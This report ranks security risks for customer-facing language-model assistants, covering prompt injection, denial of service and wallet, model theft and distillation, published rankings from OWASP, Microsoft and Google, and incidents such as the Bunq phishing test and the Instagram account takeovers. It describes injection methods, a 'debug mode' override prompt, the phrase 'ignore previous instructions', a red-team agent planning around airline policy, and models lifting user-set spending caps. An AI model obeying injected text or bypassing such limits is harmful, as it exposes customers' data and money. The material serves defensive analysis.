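# Ranking security risks for customer-facing generative AI: model theft against availability and manipulation

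## What can go wrong with a customer-facing language model, and who bears the loss?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text in response to text. Firms now use such models to answer customers' questions, take orders and handle complaints. A firm that puts a model in front of its customers is called a deployer. Many deployers do not train the model themselves but buy access from a provider, a company that trains the model and runs it on its own computers. The deployer sends requests to the model through an API, an interface that lets one program call another.

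The security threats to a customer-facing language model fall into three classes. Manipulation means getting the model to say or do something the deployer did not intend. Availability attacks knock the service offline or run up its bill. Model theft means obtaining the model, or its abilities, without permission. Common advice ranks theft last. Whether that is right depends largely on who owns each part of the system, so it helps to look at those parts before ranking the threats.

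### One request, from the message to the bill

A retailer might have a support assistant that can look up orders and issue refunds, and a customer might ask it for a refund on a kettle that arrived broken. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the path of such a request into eight stages, and some of the middle ones can repeat many times before the customer sees a reply.

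Anyone who can open the chat window can type into it, and the model cannot reliably tell a complaint from a command. An attacker can therefore send instructions instead of a question, which is called direct prompt injection. The attacker can obtain whatever the assistant is able to give, such as a discount the shop does not offer or another customer's address.

The retailer's software then adds the operator's standing instructions, called the system prompt, which customers do not normally see. An attacker may try to make the model repeat them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, judge that such a leak may matter little if the prompt holds only general guidance on behaviour. It matters much more if the prompt contains passwords, private data or the firm's own procedures. They advise operators to assume that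 outsiders may well recover the prompt.

Next the software searches the retailer's own documents (the returns policy, product pages, perhaps old support tickets) and adds the best matches to the customer's question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It gives attackers a second way in, known as indirect prompt injection. *AI Security Overview*, a guide from the non-profit security foundation OWASP, points out that an attacker only needs to get text into the collection and never has to use the chat window. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a product-review page with hidden text claiming that the user has authorised a payment to the page's creator. Retrieval can also expose documents without an attack, because the search index rarely enforces the access rights on the original files. An ordinary question can then bring back a document that the customer has no right to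 read.

The model receives all of this and produces either an answer or a request to use a tool. An attacker who collects enough answers can use them to train another model with similar abilities. If the retailer rents its model, the attacker is copying a model that belongs to someone else.

A model connected to tools can cause direct financial loss. It writes a refund request, for example, and the retailer's software pays it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe that a successful attack on a chatbot without tools yields bad text, while the same attack on a connected system can become a command to read, write, send or execute. The pattern they consider most dangerous is the "confused deputy", in which an assistant uses one person's authority to serve another's ends. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or autonomy than its task needs, increases what an attacker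 can gain. If the refund tool pays at most £30, and only against a confirmed order, a manipulated assistant can do little damage. Without those limits, an attacker could obtain large refunds, or refunds for orders that were never placed.

The reply can also do harm once it reaches the customer's browser. OWASP describes how a link or image address in the reply can carry private data to a server the attacker controls.

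Providers measure use in tokens, units of text of about three quarters of an English word, and the deployer pays for both input and output. An attacker who floods the assistant with requests can make it slow or unreachable, which is called denial of service. An attacker who makes each request expensive can run up the deployer's bill while the site stays online, which is called denial of wallet. A single message is sometimes enough to start this. Zhang and colleagues describe a message of a couple of lines that asks for ten tasks, ten sub-tasks under each, and a web search for every sub-task, all repeated until some condition is met. The first round alone requires a hundred searches.

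### How the threats map onto confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists have long sorted attacks by the property they damage. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that the system behaves as its owner intends, and availability means that it works when people need it. Each of the three classes of threat appears to match one property. OWASP puts prompt injection under integrity, resource exhaustion under availability, and copying the model under confidentiality.

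The fit is poorer than it looks, mostly because manipulation can cause several kinds of harm. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, lists prompt injection against generative systems under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. That makes sense for the retailer, because the same attack through the chat window could extract a customer's address, trigger a false refund or send the assistant into an endless loop.

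Hashemi Natanzi and Tang score each family of attack against eight objectives: the traditional three of confidentiality, integrity and availability, plus safety, privacy, fairness, accountability and control over the system's actions. Misuse of tools frequently has a primary impact on seven of the eight, direct prompt injection on five, model extraction on two (confidentiality and integrity) and resource exhaustion on only one. These counts don't rank the attacks by damage, because an outage that affects only availability can still close a shop for the day.

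Denial of wallet is also an awkward fit for the availability category, since it can succeed without making anything unavailable. It belongs beside denial of service because both attacks use up a resource that the deployer pays for, and because a deployer that hits its spending limit soon has an outage anyway.

### Three forms of model theft

"Model theft" covers three quite different events, and much of the disagreement about its importance comes from people having different ones in mind.

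Weight theft means stealing the file of learned numbers, called weights, that makes up the model. It requires an intrusion or an insider, and it gives the thief the model itself.

Model extraction means working out a model's parameters or its architecture from its answers. The attacker never touches the file.

Unauthorised distillation means training a model on another model's answers against the owner's terms. The thief gets a model that imitates the original's abilities, but does not get the original weights. Distillation is theft only when done without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper ones.

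Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Zhang and colleagues put all three under "deployment model theft", while Hashemi Natanzi and Tang treat extraction and distillation together as ways to replicate a model's functions through its API. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues gives model extraction its own index entry only for predictive systems, which classify or forecast, and not for generative ones.

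Distillation is the form of model theft with a public record of large campaigns. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three rival laboratories. In a later case, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described operators who extracted protected reasoning from its models through ordinary access, without breaking encryption or compromising a database. The victims in both reports were providers.

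### What the deployer has to lose

Amazon's cloud division, AWS (2024), sorts the uses of generative AI into five scopes, from staff using a public chatbot to a firm training a model from scratch. AWS explains that when staff use a public chatbot, the firm controls its own data and the provider controls everything else. With each step towards training its own model, the firm controls more and so has more to lose.

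A retailer building its own assistant has three main choices: rent a finished model, fine-tune an existing one, or train its own. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of the retailer's own examples, such as past support conversations, to adjust its weights for the task. Training its own model often costs millions of dollars, according to OWASP.

| At stake | Deployer rents | Deployer fine-tunes | Deployer trains its own |
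|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nothing; they are the provider's | The adjustments that tuning made; the base model is still someone else's | The whole file |
| Abilities that a rival could copy from answers | Mostly the provider's loss | The specialism that tuning added | All of them |
| Training data | None of its own | Its tuning examples | The full training set |
| System prompt and retrieved documents | The deployer's | The deployer's | The deployer's |
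| API key | The key to its account with the provider | The same, if the provider hosts the tuned model | Any keys it issues for its own service |
| Customer data and actions by tools | The deployer's | The deployer's | The deployer's |
| Outage and running costs | Lost service and a metered bill | Lost service and a metered bill, or its own machines | Lost service and its own machines |

As the table shows, manipulation and loss of service threaten every deployer, but model theft threatens a deployer only to the extent that it made the model. Under OWASP's method, a firm needs to consider model theft only if it trains or fine-tunes the model itself and either the model is valuable intellectual property or attackers could use a copy to find inputs that fool it.

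A deployer that rents its model can still suffer thefts other than model theft. An attacker could steal the system prompt, which may hold months of work, or the retrieved documents, which may hold customer records. Anyone who gets the API key, the secret code that identifies the deployer's account, can use the model at the deployer's expense. A deployer can also end up paying for an attack on the provider. If a distiller harvested answers through the retailer's assistant to copy the model's abilities, the provider would lose its exclusive hold on those abilities and the retailer would be billed for the tokens.

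Some cases do not fit into a single column. A firm can run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines. It then has no need to keep the weights secret, but it must handle the patching and capacity planning that a provider would otherwise do. When a fine-tuned model runs on a provider's computers, the firm and the provider share responsibility. One product may also combine several arrangements. OWASP gives the example of a single request that passes through a rented general model, a classifier the firm runs itself and a fine-tuned search component, and recommends recording who is responsible for each part.

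### Likelihood, impact and the common judgement

Security practitioners compare threats as different as these by their risk, which in its simplest form is likelihood multiplied by impact. A fault with a 50% chance each year of costing £10,000 has the same expected loss, £5,000 a year, as a disaster with a 1% chance of costing £500,000. Few firms have figures that reliable. OWASP suggests judging likelihood from factors such as the attacker's access, motive, budget and chance of getting caught, the number of possible attackers, and any record of past incidents.

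The retailer's chat window does badly on those tests because anyone can use it and a false refund is an obvious motive for attacking it. But the potential impact can change the assessment completely. OWASP regards indirect injection as a theoretical threat that needs no treatment if a firm's only worry is that an assistant might leak company data and the assistant cannot send data to an outsider.

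Theft is commonly considered less urgent than manipulation or an outage, which is reasonable because its losses arrive later. A company loses the money from a false refund the same day, and a customer who finds the chat unavailable may buy elsewhere within a minute. A copied model still works for its owner, who loses sales later to a cheaper imitation. Manipulation can also harm customers by exposing their private data, while theft mainly costs the owner money.

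This judgement predates the current generation of chatbots. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), a guide for security reviews at Microsoft, rated targeted manipulation of a model's output "Critical" and random disruption, which it likened to a temporary denial of service, "Important". It rated model stealing "Important in security-sensitive models, Moderate otherwise". The guide is mainly about classifiers such as spam filters, where the higher rating for theft makes sense because a spammer with a copy of the filter can test messages in private until one gets through. Theft is less of a concern for a support assistant built on a rented model, since an attacker who wants to practise can usually rent the same model.

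The judgement's weakness is that it treats what to fix first and what to spend most on as the same decision. OWASP advises starting with the highest risks and favouring cheap, quick controls, but these two rules can lead to different choices. A spending cap may take only an afternoon to set up, so it should be put in place at once, even if a runaway bill is far from the firm's largest risk. What to fix first depends on how soon the harm could occur and how little the remedy costs. The budget depends on the expected loss and how much of it further spending would prevent.

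The owner's losses from stolen weights may build up over years, but that is also a poor reason to delay protecting them, because the theft happens on one day and can't be undone. A firm that has trained its own model could sensibly cap its bill and restrict its refund tool this week, and still spend most of the year's security budget on guarding the weights.

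## Where do published rankings place model theft, and why do they disagree?

The best-known ranking of security risks for applications built on language models is OWASP's Top 10, which has had three editions since 2023. Only the first gave model theft its own entry, in tenth place. Microsoft gives the theft of a confidential model the highest grade on its severity scale for flaws in AI systems. Google pays outsiders to report flaws in its AI products, with the largest rewards for reports of attacks that tamper with a user's account. A deployer could use these rankings to justify quite different priorities, so it matters how each organisation arrived at its ranking.

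### Three editions of the OWASP list

OWASP published the first version of its list in August 2023, with the entries in order of criticality, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI*. Practitioners voted on the order, placing model denial of service fourth and model theft tenth. They had little evidence beyond their own judgment. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told ReversingLabs, a software-security company, that the risks were purely theoretical at that point.

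The second edition came out in November 2024 under the name "2025", and the third in August 2026. Respan (2026), a company that sells testing tools for AI agents, has traced every entry through all three. These are the rows that matter most for a customer-facing model:

| Risk | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
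| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Denial of service | 4 | 10, within unbounded consumption | 6, within unbounded consumption |
| Model theft | 10 | 10, within unbounded consumption | 6, within unbounded consumption |
| Misinformation ("overreliance" in 2023) | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| System prompt leakage ("hidden context exposure" in 2026) | No entry | 7 | 8 |

The same entry number can refer to different risks in different years, which can mislead anyone who works from older documents. "LLM10" meant model theft in 2023, unbounded consumption in 2025 and improper output handling in 2026, so a security questionnaire that mentions LLM10 without a year could refer to any of the three.

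Unbounded consumption is OWASP's term for letting users run a model excessively and without control. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* merges attacks that take a service down, drain its owner's money or clone its model, because they all depend on "a common class of security vulnerability", namely an application that doesn't properly limit use. Four of the entry's seven examples concern outages and cost, such as floods of input and deliberately demanding queries. The other three concern copying: collecting answers to replicate part of a model, training another model on its answers, and inferring its weights or architecture from indirect signals.

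The grouping makes sense for engineers who set usage limits, since a request quota hinders both flooding the service and copying the model through repeated queries. It is less helpful as a guide to how much theft matters. Someone who steals the weights by breaking into a server sends the model no queries, so the category's definition doesn't cover that case. OWASP evidently still meant to address weight theft, but it now does so within an entry about consumption. That entry recommends strict access controls on model repositories, and its reading list includes an account of how Meta's LLaMA model leaked.

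Copying a model through its API doesn't always look excessive. Anthropic's figures for the campaigns against Claude average roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy, honest customer could also reach.

Denial of service fell from fourth place to tenth when OWASP added runaway bills and model theft to it. The merger can't explain that fall, because a combined category ought to be at least as serious as the worst risk in it. Either voters had become less worried about outages or other entries, two of them new, had overtaken it. An entry's rank always depends on the other entries in the list. Advait Patel, a security engineer interviewed by ReversingLabs, made this point about improper output handling, which dropped from fifth to tenth in 2026. Patel thought it fell because everything above it had become more urgent, not because the risk itself had shrunk.

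### Why unbounded consumption rose to sixth

OWASP attributes the rise to cost asymmetry, meaning that an attacker can trigger very expensive computation while spending almost nothing. It lists crafted prompts, stolen credentials and manipulated workflows as the means. Invicti, which sells security-testing software, quotes the passage in its analysis *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

Excessive resource use has become a more pressing risk because the products have changed. Reasoning models may work through a problem at length before they answer. Many models accept images and audio as well as text, and tools increase the number of calls that one message triggers. Eilon Cohen, head of research at Pillar Security, told ReversingLabs that an agent caught in a loop can exhaust a budget even without an attacker. OWASP now asks for limits on tokens and spending because limiting the number of requests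 does little to stop a few very expensive ones.

None of this is about theft, but the 2026 entry still covers it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) includes model cloning in its description of the category, and Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a Chinese guide based on OWASP's own document, lists model extraction beside outages and denial of wallet. But cost asymmetry describes distillation poorly, because a distiller wants the answers and normally has to buy them. The owner is harmed mainly because a rival model learns from those answers, and only slightly by the cost of producing them.

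The category's rise from tenth to sixth doesn't show whether practitioners worry more or less about model theft than they did. The reasons OWASP gives would have moved the category up even if all copying had stopped in 2025. Voters last had a separate entry for model theft in 2023, and nobody can recover their view of it from an entry it shares with other risks.

### How OWASP combined votes with incidents

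The 2026 edition was the first to use anything besides votes. The project gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It built classifiers to sort the records into categories, and these found enough detail to sort 6,639 of them. The project dropped the other 1,075, about 14%. The final ranking gave the vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter. ReversingLabs reports that the project leaders didn't want one noisy year of data to overrule hundreds of practitioners, but wanted to ensure that a wide gap between practitioners' beliefs and the evidence could move an entry.

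Misinformation, meaning false output that people or programs act on, had the widest gap. It ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incidents, and finished seventh, up from ninth. If it came ninth in the vote and second in the incidents, for example, the weighted average would be 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 7.25, close to its final position.

The same arithmetic doesn't explain why prompt injection ranks first. Voters put it first, but incidents alone would have put it outside the top ten, so its weighted average would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Invicti reports that the vote and the incidents agreed fully on sensitive information disclosure. If that risk came second in both, it would average 2 and would have taken first place. OWASP therefore can't simply have averaged positions. It more likely averaged some kind of score, with prompt injection far enough ahead in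 the vote to stay first despite scoring low on incidents.

OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defence effect". It argues that security teams put so much effort and money into stopping these attacks that fewer clean examples reach a public database, so the count understates the risk. Invicti calls this the main reason prompt injection kept first place. ReversingLabs, however, reports that the three-to-one weighting determined every final position. If so, the defence effect had no influence on the ranking, and OWASP offered it afterwards to explain a gap between the vote and the data.

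This explanation is plausible. Jason Soroko, a senior fellow at the security company Sectigo, told ReversingLabs that instructions and data reach a model through the same channel, so mitigations reduce the probability of an attack but cannot eliminate it. If many people work to contain a flaw that nobody can remove, it could well cause few incidents and still deserve to rank first.

A low count has other possible explanations, though. Attackers may have had little to gain from chatbots without tools. The sorting may also have hidden some injections, because the list mixes causes with consequences. Eric describes a diagram in the 2026 document that arranges the ten entries in rings, with ways in at the edge, amplifiers such as excessive agency in the middle, and final harms at the centre. An injected instruction that makes the retailer's assistant reveal a customer's address would be prompt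 injection at the edge and sensitive information disclosure at the centre. If the classifiers filed such a record by its result, the count would omit the injection even though no defender had stopped it.

Figures on blocked attempts would help distinguish between these explanations, as would a comparison of incident rates at firms with strong and weak defences. Without such data, the effect of defences is hard to test, and the same reasoning could justify keeping any risk at the top of the list, however few incidents it produced.

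### Whether copying is undercounted too

Model theft is probably undercounted too, but for a different reason. Prompt injection leaves few records when defenders stop it, whereas copying a model can leave none even when it succeeds. Customers notice an outage and finance staff eventually notice a runaway bill, but someone distilling a model only submits questions and collects the answers. Indusface, a security vendor, describes model extraction as often the hardest of the consumption attacks to detect because it triggers none of the usual availability or security alerts.

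OWASP's choice of sources widens the gap. A vulnerability database lists flaws in software, and distillation through ordinary access, as in OpenAI's case, doesn't involve such a flaw. Counting records also ignores the size of each incident. Even if someone filed the campaigns against Anthropic, they would enter OWASP's corpus as one record, or perhaps three, alongside thousands of individual software bugs.

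There is some direct evidence that model theft is undercounted. When Anthropic and OpenAI looked for distillation, they found large, organised campaigns, and they probably missed some. But both companies own famous models whose abilities competitors badly want, so their reports are little help in judging the risk to a retailer with a fine-tuned support assistant. For the retailer, an empty incident record is equally consistent with someone copying the assistant unnoticed and with nobody thinking it worth the trouble.

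The incident data should therefore carry very little weight on theft, in either direction. The defence effect is at least visible in what firms spend on blocking injections, but an undetected theft leaves no such sign. The possibility of undetected theft is a reason to look harder, not to assume the worst.

Correcting the incident count would not change OWASP's order much. By the rough arithmetic above, an entry that jumped from tenth to first in the incident ranking would improve its weighted average by 0.25 × 9, or 2.25 places. The vote would still decide most of the result, and voters presumably know no more about hidden copying than anyone else.

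### Microsoft's severity grades

Microsoft publishes a table of severity grades for flaws in AI systems, which its security response centre uses as a guideline when it sorts incoming reports. The grades describe how bad the result would be if someone exploited the flaw. The centre considers ease of exploitation as well, but the table has no column for how often an attack occurs. As it stood in November 2024, it graded the threats most relevant here as follows:

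| Flaw | Condition | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Takes another user's data or acts with that user's privileges, with no action by the victim ("zero-click") | Critical |
| Prompt injection | The same, but the victim has to click something | Important |
| Prompt injection | Only influences what the model writes | Content issue, handled separately |
| Model stealing | The architecture or weights are confidential | Critical |
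| Model stealing | They are "general" information | Important |
| Model stealing | They are public | Low |
| System prompt extraction | Any | Not in scope |

Theft and manipulation therefore both receive the top grade. In their 2019 guide, also from Microsoft, Marshall and colleagues rated model stealing Important at most.

The grade for model stealing also covers copying by imitation. In Microsoft's example, an attacker creates a functionally equivalent copy using only the model's responses. The grade applies only if the attacker can reach sufficient accuracy, so a vague resemblance between two chatbots wouldn't count.

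The table leaves out some threats because Microsoft already had grades for them. *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, the Microsoft post that introduced the scheme, puts weights stolen from a badly configured storage account under the older category of information disclosure, and a model slowed by an attacker under denial of service. Leaving outages out of the AI table therefore doesn't show that Microsoft thinks they are unimportant.

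Microsoft and OWASP are closer on system prompts than their rankings imply. Microsoft generally uses "not in scope" when an attack affects only the attacker, and a system prompt displayed in the attacker's own chat window fits that description. OWASP ranks hidden context exposure eighth on its list but, like Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, tells developers to assume that outsiders can discover the hidden context. Google took a middle position in its 2023 rules for AI bug reports, accepting prompt extraction only when the extracted text contained sensitive information.

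The table grades theft by how confidential the model is, which is its most useful feature for a deployer. For a retailer that runs an unmodified open-weight model, theft is graded Low. If the retailer has fine-tuned that model on private support conversations and treats the result as confidential, the grade is Critical. A retailer that rents a provider's model may well be using something confidential, but the secret belongs to the provider. Microsoft wrote its grades for its own products, many of which hold other people's data, so a deployer would have to regrade each row for what it owns.

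### What Google pays for

In October 2025, Google set up a separate bug bounty for its AI products, which pays outside researchers for reporting flaws. Model theft and persistent denial of service both qualify for payment, but the top reward is for attacks on users' accounts and data. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that an attack that modifies a victim's account or data, which Google calls a rogue action, earns up to $20,000 in a flagship product such as Search or the Gemini app and up to $15,000 in a standard one. A leak of sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in either tier and up to $10,000 in Google's remaining AI products. Bonus multipliers can raise the payment for a single report to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

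Google's bounty program does not cover prompt injections or jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) in themselves, whereas OWASP has ranked prompt injection first three times running. The two differ mostly in how they label attacks. Google, like Microsoft, classifies attacks by what happens to the victim, while OWASP's first entry is the name of a technique. Google considers a bounty the wrong way to handle complaints about what a model writes, but it pays for attacks that change a victim's account, and its 2023 rules expressly included prompt injections with that effect.

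Google and Microsoft treat model theft differently. Under its 2023 rules, Google accepted a theft report only if the researcher had extracted the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model. The 2025 scope, as SecurityWeek describes it, likewise refers to the exfiltration of model parameters. Because a distilled copy is never exact, a researcher who trained a close imitation of a Google model on its answers would have earned nothing under the 2023 rules, while the same attack on a confidential Microsoft model could be rated Critical. Google did not explain why it excluded imprecise extraction. One likely reason is that anyone with access can collect answers, which leaves engineers no particular bug to fix.

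Bug bounties are a poor measure of the damage a flaw could cause, because they only have to be large enough to make skilled people look for flaws and report them. Google had paid a little over $430,000 for all AI-related reports by October 2025. Its maximum reward is $30,000, even for extracting a model's complete parameters, and that is a small fraction of what they cost to train. Google also pays $5,000 more for a data leak in the Gemini app than for the same leak in a minor integration. The lack of a top reward for model theft does not mean that Google considers it minor, since the company said in its 2023 rules that it places a high priority on protecting its models as intellectual property.

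### The same two attacks under each ranking

Two attacks illustrate the differences. In the first, a hidden instruction in a document makes an assistant send another customer's data to the attacker without the victim clicking anything. In the second, a rival trains its own model on a confidential model's answers.

| Basis of the ranking | Hidden instruction takes customer data | Rival trains on the model's answers |
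|---|---|---|
| Expert concern, with some weight for incidents (OWASP 2026) | First | One part of the sixth entry |
| Recorded incidents alone (OWASP's corpus) | Outside the ten if filed as prompt injection, near the top if filed as disclosure | Probably no record |
| Severity if it happens (Microsoft) | Critical | Critical, if the copy is accurate enough |
| Price of a bug report (Google) | Up to $15,000 | Nothing under the 2023 rules |

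A firm can't average these rows into a better ranking, because they measure different things. Patel made a similar point about OWASP's two sources, noting that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about and the incidents reflect what has caused harm. Severity leaves out likelihood, and a bounty depends on what the company wants outsiders to search for. None of the four estimates expected loss, which a deployer needs to divide a budget.

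They also reflect different points of view. Microsoft and Google are protecting both the models they own or host and a very large number of users. OWASP's voters defend applications of every kind, and since December 2025 the project has kept a separate Top 10 for agents, meaning models that act through tools and carry memory between sessions. A retailer whose assistant issues refunds is on the border between the two OWASP lists, so third place for excessive agency may understate the retailer's exposure.

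The customer-data attack scores high on most of these measures, and it would hurt any deployer that holds customer records. Results for the copying attack range from the top grade to no payment, depending on how exact the copy must be and whether the model was already public. Citing OWASP to place theft at the bottom means relying on the 2023 edition, in which practitioners voted before they had incidents to check their judgement against.

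## What harm does manipulation do, and how quickly?

Prompt injection ranks first on OWASP's list mostly because of votes. Recorded cases are a better guide to how much harm manipulation does, and they vary widely. A car dealer's chatbot once agreed to sell a car for a dollar, and the dealer lost almost nothing. In 2026, an Instagram support assistant helped strangers take over as many as 20,000 accounts. The harm depended on what each assistant had the power to do.

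### Why a model follows the wrong text

A language model receives the operator's instructions, the customer's message and any retrieved documents as a single run of text, and predicts the next token from all of it. Nothing in that process reliably separates instructions to follow from material to work on.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection is so hard to fix by comparing it with an older attack on databases. Many programs query databases in a language called SQL. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into an ordinary web form, and a badly written site runs it as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's entry to the database separately, so that the database never executes the entry.

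Language models have no such separation. Developers can mark retrieved text as data, or train a model to give the operator's instructions priority. Both measures make the model less likely to follow the wrong text, but neither guarantees that it won't. Blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" works even less well, because an attacker can keep rewording the request. David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fully fixed, and advises firms not to use a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

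### Attacks typed into the chat

Direct injection requires little more than the ability to write. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a financial assistant that it is now in debug mode and must print the last ten credit card numbers it processed. If the assistant has never had access to card numbers, the worst result is that it makes up ten numbers.

The attacker may be a customer who wants something the rules don't allow. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) presents a benchmark of 100 attack scripts for ten common customer-service scenarios, focusing on profit-seeking users who talk an assistant into giving them benefits they aren't entitled to. People have always tried this on human staff, but an assistant is available all night and can't detect repeated attempts unless the firm keeps records across sessions.

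Some of these attacks look like ordinary complaints. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) describes CRAFT, a team of AI agents that tests customer-service assistants by attacking them. Before a conversation starts, CRAFT identifies the parts of the firm's policy that would block its request and plans how to get around them. In one example, it misleads an airline's assistant into changing a basic economy booking, which the airline's policy forbids. A filter that looks for hostile commands could easily miss such a conversation, because most of it would be plausible claims about a ticket.

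### Attacks hidden in what the assistant reads

The victim of indirect injection is often the person using the assistant. The security company Blue41 demonstrated this on the assistant of Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes how a tester sent €0.02 to a customer's account and wrote instructions into the payment's description. When the customer later asked the assistant to show recent transactions, the software fetched the description too. The model followed the instructions and showed the customer a personalised phishing message inside the bank's own app.

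No customer lost money, because this was a test. At two cents per account, planting the text in 10,000 accounts would cost an attacker €200. Each target would still have to ask about their transactions and believe the reply, so the delay between attack and harm could be an hour or several months.

A tool's results can also contain instructions. Zhang and colleagues imagine an assistant that searches a mailbox and finds an email claiming that the search failed and that deleting the "Project" folder will fix the problem. For a retailer, such instructions might appear in a delivery note or in the reason a customer types into a returns form.

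### How tools turn a wrong sentence into a wrong action

David C suggests estimating the damage by assuming that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, then asking what the worst outcome would be. Some features that look harmless seem much more dangerous under this assumption.

Many support chatbots can email customers a transcript of their conversation. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, recounts how Inti De Ceukelaire, a researcher at the security company Intigriti, used that feature to send phishing emails. De Ceukelaire forged a sender's address so that the chatbot treated the request as a real customer's, then typed an instruction that shaped the message. The email came from the company's own support mailbox, so the recipient had good reason to trust it. De Ceukelaire earned more than $50,000 in bug bounties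 from a few weekends of testing customer-service chatbots. Companies chose how much to pay for these warnings, so the total doesn't measure what criminals have taken by the same method.

Excessive agency multiplies the harm that manipulation does. If people try to manipulate the retailer's assistant 1,000 times in a year and succeed once in every 200 attempts, they succeed five times.

- If the assistant can only talk, the retailer has five embarrassing replies.
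- If it can refund up to £30, the loss is at most £150.
- If it can refund any order, and the attackers choose orders of £800, the loss is £4,000.
- If it can search every customer's record, a single success might expose the whole customer file, and the other four hardly matter.

The model is equally easy to fool in all four cases.

A limit helps only if the model can't remove it. *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026), an article on the payments news site PYMNTS, reports on tests by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale. Nine of the ten frontier models tested bypassed policies that users had set and lifted the spending caps. A model can ignore a retailer's instruction in the system prompt to "never refund more than £30", but it can't issue a larger refund if the payment software rejects anything above £30.

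### The Instagram takeovers

The largest documented case from 2026 involved Meta. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that in March the company announced it was extending AI support, with the power to reset passwords, to all Facebook and Instagram accounts. Meta advertised "Solutions, not just suggestions" and, according to The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*, also presented the assistant as a defence against account takeovers.

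Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, describes a video of the attack, in which an attacker takes over someone else's account with one conversation. The attacker asks the assistant to link the account to a new email address, the assistant sends a code to that address, and the attacker uses the code to set a new password.

Meta took much longer to notice. Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached* reports that Meta told Maine's attorney general the breach began on 17 April and that it discovered the breach 44 days later, on 31 May. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* cites 404 Media's reporting that people on the messaging service Telegram had been discussing the flaw since March.

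Meta told Nebraska's attorney general in its *Incident Notification* (2026) that it disabled the tool and cancelled outstanding reset links on the day it found the problem, but the takeovers may have continued. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that more users complained of losing their accounts two days later, and that members of the Telegram channels claimed the method still worked.

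Meta put the number of people potentially affected at 20,225. It counted users whose passwords had been reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an intruder had probably entered. According to SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse*, the true figure may be lower because some of the suspected intruders may have been account owners who were locked out and using the tool as intended.

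The account holders suffered most of the visible harm. Attackers posted pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official. They also took short account names, which collectors prize, and claimed they could resell them for more than half a million dollars, though the thieves' own estimate deserves some suspicion. Anyone who got into an account could have read the holder's private messages, date of birth and phone number, but Meta doesn't know what anyone looked at. Victims told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human. None of these figures includes Meta's own costs, such as the clean-up, the legal notices and the loss of the tool while engineers repaired it.

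Meta said the support tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". It blamed a bug in a separate code path that kept the system from checking whether the new email address belonged to the account. The Decoder also places the fault in the code path that the assistant could call, which lacked the usual safeguard. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecoms company Lumen, focused more on the assistant, telling Krebs on Security that chatbots are as open to persuasion as human support staff.

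Meta's explanation is technically sound but a weak defence. Attackers needed hardly any persuasion because the check was missing, though persuading the assistant would have gained them nothing had it been in place. The case is a much clearer example of excessive agency than of prompt injection, so anyone counting injection incidents might reasonably leave it out. The hackers said the method failed on accounts with a second login check, which the assistant could not waive. For deployers, the case shows that a conversational front end can expose a missing check to anyone willing to ask.

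### When the firm pays for its chatbot's mistake

A firm can owe a customer money for a chatbot's wrong answer even when nobody has attacked the chatbot. The standard example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

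The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it wasn't liable for information its chatbot gave. It found that the airline had been negligent in what it told Moffatt and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked, so the case may not have involved a language model. But the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, so its reasoning didn't depend on the technology.

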